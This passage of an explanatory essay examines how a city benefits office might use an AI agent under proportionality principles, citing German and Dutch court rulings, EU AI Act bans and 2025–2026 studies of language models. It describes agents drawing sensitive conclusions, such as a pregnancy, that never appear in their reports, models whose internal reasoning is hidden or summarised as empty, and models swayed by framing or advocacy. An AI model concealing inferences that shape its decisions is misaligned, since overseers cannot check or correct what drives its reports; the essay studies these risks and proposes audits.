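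In 2024 the German government commissioned researchers at a Max Planck institute to attempt such an account. They graded more than 3,200 legal powers by criteria such as the type of data and how long the surveillance may last, according to the Max Planck Society's *What is the current state of Germany's security laws?* (2025). They rated most of the powers moderately intrusive. They could not establish how much surveillance takes place, because most authorities have no reliable figures on how often they use their powers. A mild power that officials use very often may burden the public more than a severe one they rarely use. *How to design a surveillance barometer* notes that people who debate new powers usually know little or nothing about how authorities use the existing ones.

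A city could do better, because its software can log every case. It could count how many agents draw conclusions about each resident in a year and require special approval above a certain number. Suppose twelve agents each check one resident in ten. If they chose people independently, 72% of residents would face at least one check and under 3% would face four or more. But people who depend on the city for income and housing appear in more of its registers, so the same people would be checked repeatedly. The city has to count checks per person because an average would not show who is checked most.

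Such a count creates a new file showing which departments have looked into whom, though the city could reduce the privacy risk by storing only totals under a code. It also gives a check of someone's address the same weight as a conclusion about her child. And it leaves out the police, the tax office and private companies, which the city does not control. The German judges set no numerical limit, so any limit the city chose would be a guess.

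### Conclusions an agent never writes down

The form for the benefits agent has no field for pregnancy. The agent might still infer from the pattern of a recipient's payments that she is pregnant, and then judge it more likely that a partner has moved in. Its report would mention only the partner. A limit on what the agent may state cannot prevent this, because the forbidden conclusion, that she is pregnant, never appears in the report.

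In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for hidden conclusions about users in several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. They found internal patterns that represent a user's level of expertise. Altering these patterns changed the models' behavior in a question-answering task and a hiring task. A user's gender, race and socioeconomic status influenced the patterns even where tests of the models' outputs found no difference between groups. This does not prove that the patterns distort decisions in ordinary use, but it makes such test results less reassuring.

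Other research suggests that personal traits can affect how models judge people. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested how language models assessed artificial job candidates whose qualifications the researchers had quantified. The models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled candidates. The researchers attributed this partly to alignment, the training meant to make models behave as their developers intend. The candidates' profiles stated these traits, so the experiment does not show how often models act on traits they infer.

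An agent's explanation of its reasoning may not help much. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 analysed court cases, using on average between about 1,700 and 3,550 tokens (words or parts of words) of internal reasoning per case. OpenAI's interface returned at most a short summary of this reasoning, and the summary was empty in up to half the cases, depending on the instructions.

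An unstated conclusion is arguably harmless if no official learns of it and it changes nothing. The office should therefore test for effects by giving the agent each file twice, once with the clue to a pregnancy and once without. If the agent reports a second adult in 60 of 500 files with the clue and in 35 without, the clue probably influences the results, and the office should remove it from what the agent reads.

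This test covers only the traits and clues that somebody thought to vary. An office that uses an open-weight model can examine the model's internal patterns too, but it still has to know what to look for. With a closed model, the office depends on the supplier for that examination. Keeping data away from the agent remains the safest protection, although records the agent needs can also contain clues to a pregnancy.

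### Groups and people outside the data

In *Predictive Privacy* (2021), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff writes that an organisation violates someone's predictive privacy if it uses data about many other people to predict something sensitive about her without her knowledge or against her will. The others may all have consented, and she may have disclosed very little.

For its own test, the benefits office could use records volunteered by couples to learn what a hidden couple's water use looks like. The volunteers would have no reason to complain, and although the people the agent later checks had no say in the test, each can at least object once the agent opens her file.

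A conclusion that names no one is harder to object to. Suppose the office concludes that recipients in the harbour district hide partners more often than others, and sends more inspectors there. Everyone in the district bears the consequences, but no resident can point to an inference about herself. The German factors for seriousness make this problem worse because they class results about places as less serious than results about people. An office that followed them would be inclined to flag districts instead of individuals.

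Trapp (2026), in *Die Vermessung des Verdachts*, asks what changes when software increasingly helps decide what the state sees and where it looks. One danger is that the software's conclusions appear to confirm themselves. Suppose 2% of recipients in both the harbour district and the hill district hide a partner, but the office inspects 400 recipients by the harbour and 100 on the hill. It finds eight cases by the harbour and two on the hill. An agent that counts only cases will conclude that the problem is four times as large by the harbour and recommend still more inspections there.

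The office can correct this mistake by comparing cases per inspection and choosing some inspections at random. Judges can also consider effects on groups when they assess an interference with individual rights. In 2010 the German court noted that phone records could reveal who has influence inside an association and how it reaches decisions, and treated this as one reason retaining them was a serious interference. But somebody still has to bring the case. Discrimination law helps if the district is a proxy for ethnic origin, but it may offer nothing to people whose only common trait is that they rent small flats near the water.

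### Harms that nobody challenges

About 34,000 additional complainants supported the challenge to the data retention law, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Data retention unconstitutional in its present form* (2010). The law was public and affected practically everyone, so people knew they had grounds to complain. An agent that checks a few thousand benefit files without publicity will not draw as many complainants, because it affects fewer people and they may not know about the checks.

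When officials do not have to notify the people affected, an organisation may bring a challenge instead. The human rights organisation NJCM and other claimants did this in the Dutch case about the SyRI fraud detection system, analysed in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025). An organisation can challenge a published law this way, but hardly a decision about a welfare recipient it has never heard of.

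Even people who know about a mistake seldom sue. Option B wrongly flags 64 of the 2,000 recipients. If each of them had a 1% chance of going to court, there would be a 53% chance that none of them did. The cases that do reach court will also be unusual. Someone who lost her payments has a reason to hire a lawyer, but someone who was cleared after a caseworker asked about her private life has lost no money. Judges will therefore see few of the intrusions that end without a penalty, even if these are the most common kind.

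The notice in the office's record of each inference helps, as do random audits. But a letter about a possible undeclared partner can cause trouble if the wrong person opens it, and an auditor on the city's payroll has no duty to take the recipient's side. The city could pay an outside lawyer to argue against the office in a sample of cases. Fifty cases at two hours each would take 100 hours. This would supply some of the opposing arguments a court normally hears, but the lawyer would know only what is in the file, so could not point out, for example, that the man on the lease is the recipient's brother.

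### Deference and paperwork

Judges often defer to the government on facts and forecasts. In 2010 the German court let the legislature regard data retention as suitable because it created leads that would not otherwise exist. The court also let it regard retention as necessary, because the judges could identify no less intrusive method that allowed equally comprehensive investigations. This restraint is reasonable because judges are not experts on police work and voters can replace legislators. But a forecast that a court accepts at the outset needs checking later, and the authority may never test it. The Max Planck researchers warn that without figures on surveillance, nobody can weigh its proportionality properly.

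An office can complete a written assessment to justify a decision it has already made. A data protection impact assessment is meant to identify and reduce a project's risks. The Dutch government carried one out for SyRI, but the legislation still allowed officials to analyse almost any type of personal data.

Language models make such paperwork very easy to produce. In the experiment by Raina and colleagues, law students found the expected steps of the European Court of Human Rights' test in 96% of their checks of GPT-5.4's analyses, even when the researchers had not told the model which steps to follow. A manager who has already bought an agent could ask a model to justify the purchase and get a tidy four-step assessment within a minute, so having all the right headings is now almost no evidence that anyone thought about them.

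The office can make its paperwork harder to fake by fixing the tolerance and the pass mark before testing, as proposed earlier. It can also test the reviewer by having an auditor secretly add requests that ought to fail, for example because the "specific fact" came from the agent itself. If the reviewer approves 12 out of 20 such requests, the reviewer's other approvals are weak evidence that those requests deserved to pass. This test works for recurring decisions, but not for the decision to buy an agent, which happens once and often before anyone has written an assessment.

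### Letting a language model do the weighing

One reviewer needs about ten weeks to approve 2,000 cases, and a language model could do it in an afternoon. The office might also delegate the proportionality judgment without meaning to, because an agent with permission to open a source "if proportionate" has to decide for itself what counts as proportionate.

The best evidence for delegation comes from *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which repeated with GPT-5 an experiment that other researchers had run on 61 US federal judges. A woman had suffered $750,000 of harm such as pain and scarring in a car accident. Kansas law capped her compensation for it at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the judges had to decide which state's law applied. Some had to follow a firm rule, the law of the place where the accident happened, while others had to apply a standard, the law of the state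 with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The judges reached the legally expected answer 52% of the time, while GPT-5 reached it in all 200 runs.

This result is impressive, but the researchers who designed the case meant the standard to have one right answer, the law of the state where both parties lived. Balancing often has no single right answer. Posner and Saran also suggest that some judges departed from the expected answer because they thought the cap was unjust to a badly injured woman. If so, the figures partly measure how willing the judges were to exercise discretion.

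Raina and colleagues came closer to proportionality review. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent Strasbourg cases about freedom of expression and asked whether the state had violated the Convention. Depending on its instructions, the model was right in 77% to 82% of the 22 cases they evaluated, while answering "violation" every time would have been right in 77%. Law students rated much of the reasoning as good, but well-argued answers were hardly more likely to be correct than poorly argued ones.

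GPT-5.4's analysis of proportionality was often shallow. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, the Court accepted that staff could not reasonably search large numbers of them for hidden messages. The model overlooked this. The benefits office's cases also depend on such practical details, for example whether a recipient who did not answer a letter can read it.

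The way someone presents a case can also change the result. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) had eleven models score government actions that limited people's rights, from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse), using 144 scenarios in eight languages. The models gave lower scores to more severe restrictions, as they should. But GPT-3.5's average rose from 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi for the same scenarios. In English, the models scored the actions 3.1 points higher on average when told to defend government authority than when told to defend individual rights. Claude Sonnet 4 was much steadier, averaging 2.4 even when told to defend the government. An office that instructs its agent to "protect public money" may therefore bias the result without changing any of the grades.

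Skilled advocacy has a similar effect. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested 20 model configurations as judges of 15 appeals on which human judges had disagreed, with four models acting as advocates. Each advocate argued both sides, so if only the merits mattered, each would have won half the time. Stronger advocates typically won between 58% and 71% of the time. Some effect is desirable, because a good judge should respond to good arguments. But an excellent advocate may present the benefits office's request, while the recipient has no advocate and does not know about the request.

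Models can also give different answers to the same question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), three models were each asked 500 legal questions repeatedly and gave conflicting answers on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of them. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested 15 models on judicial decisions and found an average inconsistency of more than 15%, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. GPT-5's perfect record suggests that newer models are steadier, at least when the law gives a clear answer, and the models on sale now are newer still. Human judges are inconsistent too. But a model that always gives the same answer could repeat one mistake 2,000 times, whereas several human reviewers would at least make different mistakes.

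For now, the office could use a model to look for objections to a request and leave the decision to a person. It could run the model several times with different wording, including once with instructions to defend the recipient, and give the reviewer every objection. Mistakes would then matter less. The reviewer could dismiss a bad objection in a minute, and if the model missed one, the request would still be examined as well as it is now, as long as the reviewer did not treat an empty list as approval.

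### Flat prohibitions

The main alternative to weighing is to forbid certain practices outright, as Article 5 of the EU's AI Act does for uses that legislators considered unacceptable. The table shows how some of these prohibitions would apply to the benefits office.

| Prohibited practice | Likely effect on the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits | Could rule out a list of recipients whose profiles suggest future fraud, but probably not checking a lease against the register |
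| Social scoring that leads to disadvantages in an unrelated setting, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | Could rule out cutting payments because of a score for general trustworthiness |
| Using biometric data to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation | None if the agent reads only written records, even if a partner's name reveals a recipient's sexual orientation |
| Building face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet | Rules out building a database like Clearview's to look for partners |

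None of these prohibitions would clearly stop the agent from inferring a pregnancy from ordinary records. They target specific technologies and uses, but an agent can reach a sensitive conclusion in many ways.

Where a prohibition applies, it has advantages over weighing. Recipients know in advance what the office may not do, and an official under pressure from the mayor has no grade to adjust. The experiment with federal judges offers some support, although the sample was small. The judges applied the compensation cap less often than the law required, by 8 percentage points under the firm rule and 17 under the standard. Software also handles firm rules well, since the gateway can block every request for social media posts without deciding whether any is proportionate.

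Defenders of proportionality can reply that somebody had to weigh the interests before writing the rule. For example, the medical and safety exception to the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work reflects a judgement about when the benefit justifies the intrusion. The ban on social scoring contains the word "disproportionate", so whoever applies it may have to do some of the weighing again. The same thing happened in the data retention case. German law forbids the state to stockpile personal data for undefined purposes. The judges called this prohibition absolute, but held that it did not necessarily cover storing the phone records of almost the entire population, because a law could define the purposes.

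The reply is correct, but it matters who does the weighing and when. Legislators do it in public, before they know whose records will be searched, and their opponents can answer them. A caseworker or an agent does it when one woman's records are already open and fraud seems possible. Making the decision earlier reduces the temptation to justify one more search.

A rule can also forbid useful inferences. Suppose pregnant recipients are entitled to a supplement and 300 of them have not claimed it. A ban on inferring pregnancy would stop the agent from finding them. The office could send everyone a leaflet instead, but some of the 300 would probably still miss out. A weighing test could allow the search for this purpose, but it might later allow a search for a less generous purpose.

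Prohibitions also share some of the weaknesses of proportionality review. A ban on inferring pregnancy is ineffective against a conclusion the agent never writes down, and people cannot complain if they don't know that the office broke the rule. A ban on opening a source is much easier to check, because the gateway's log shows whether the agent opened it.
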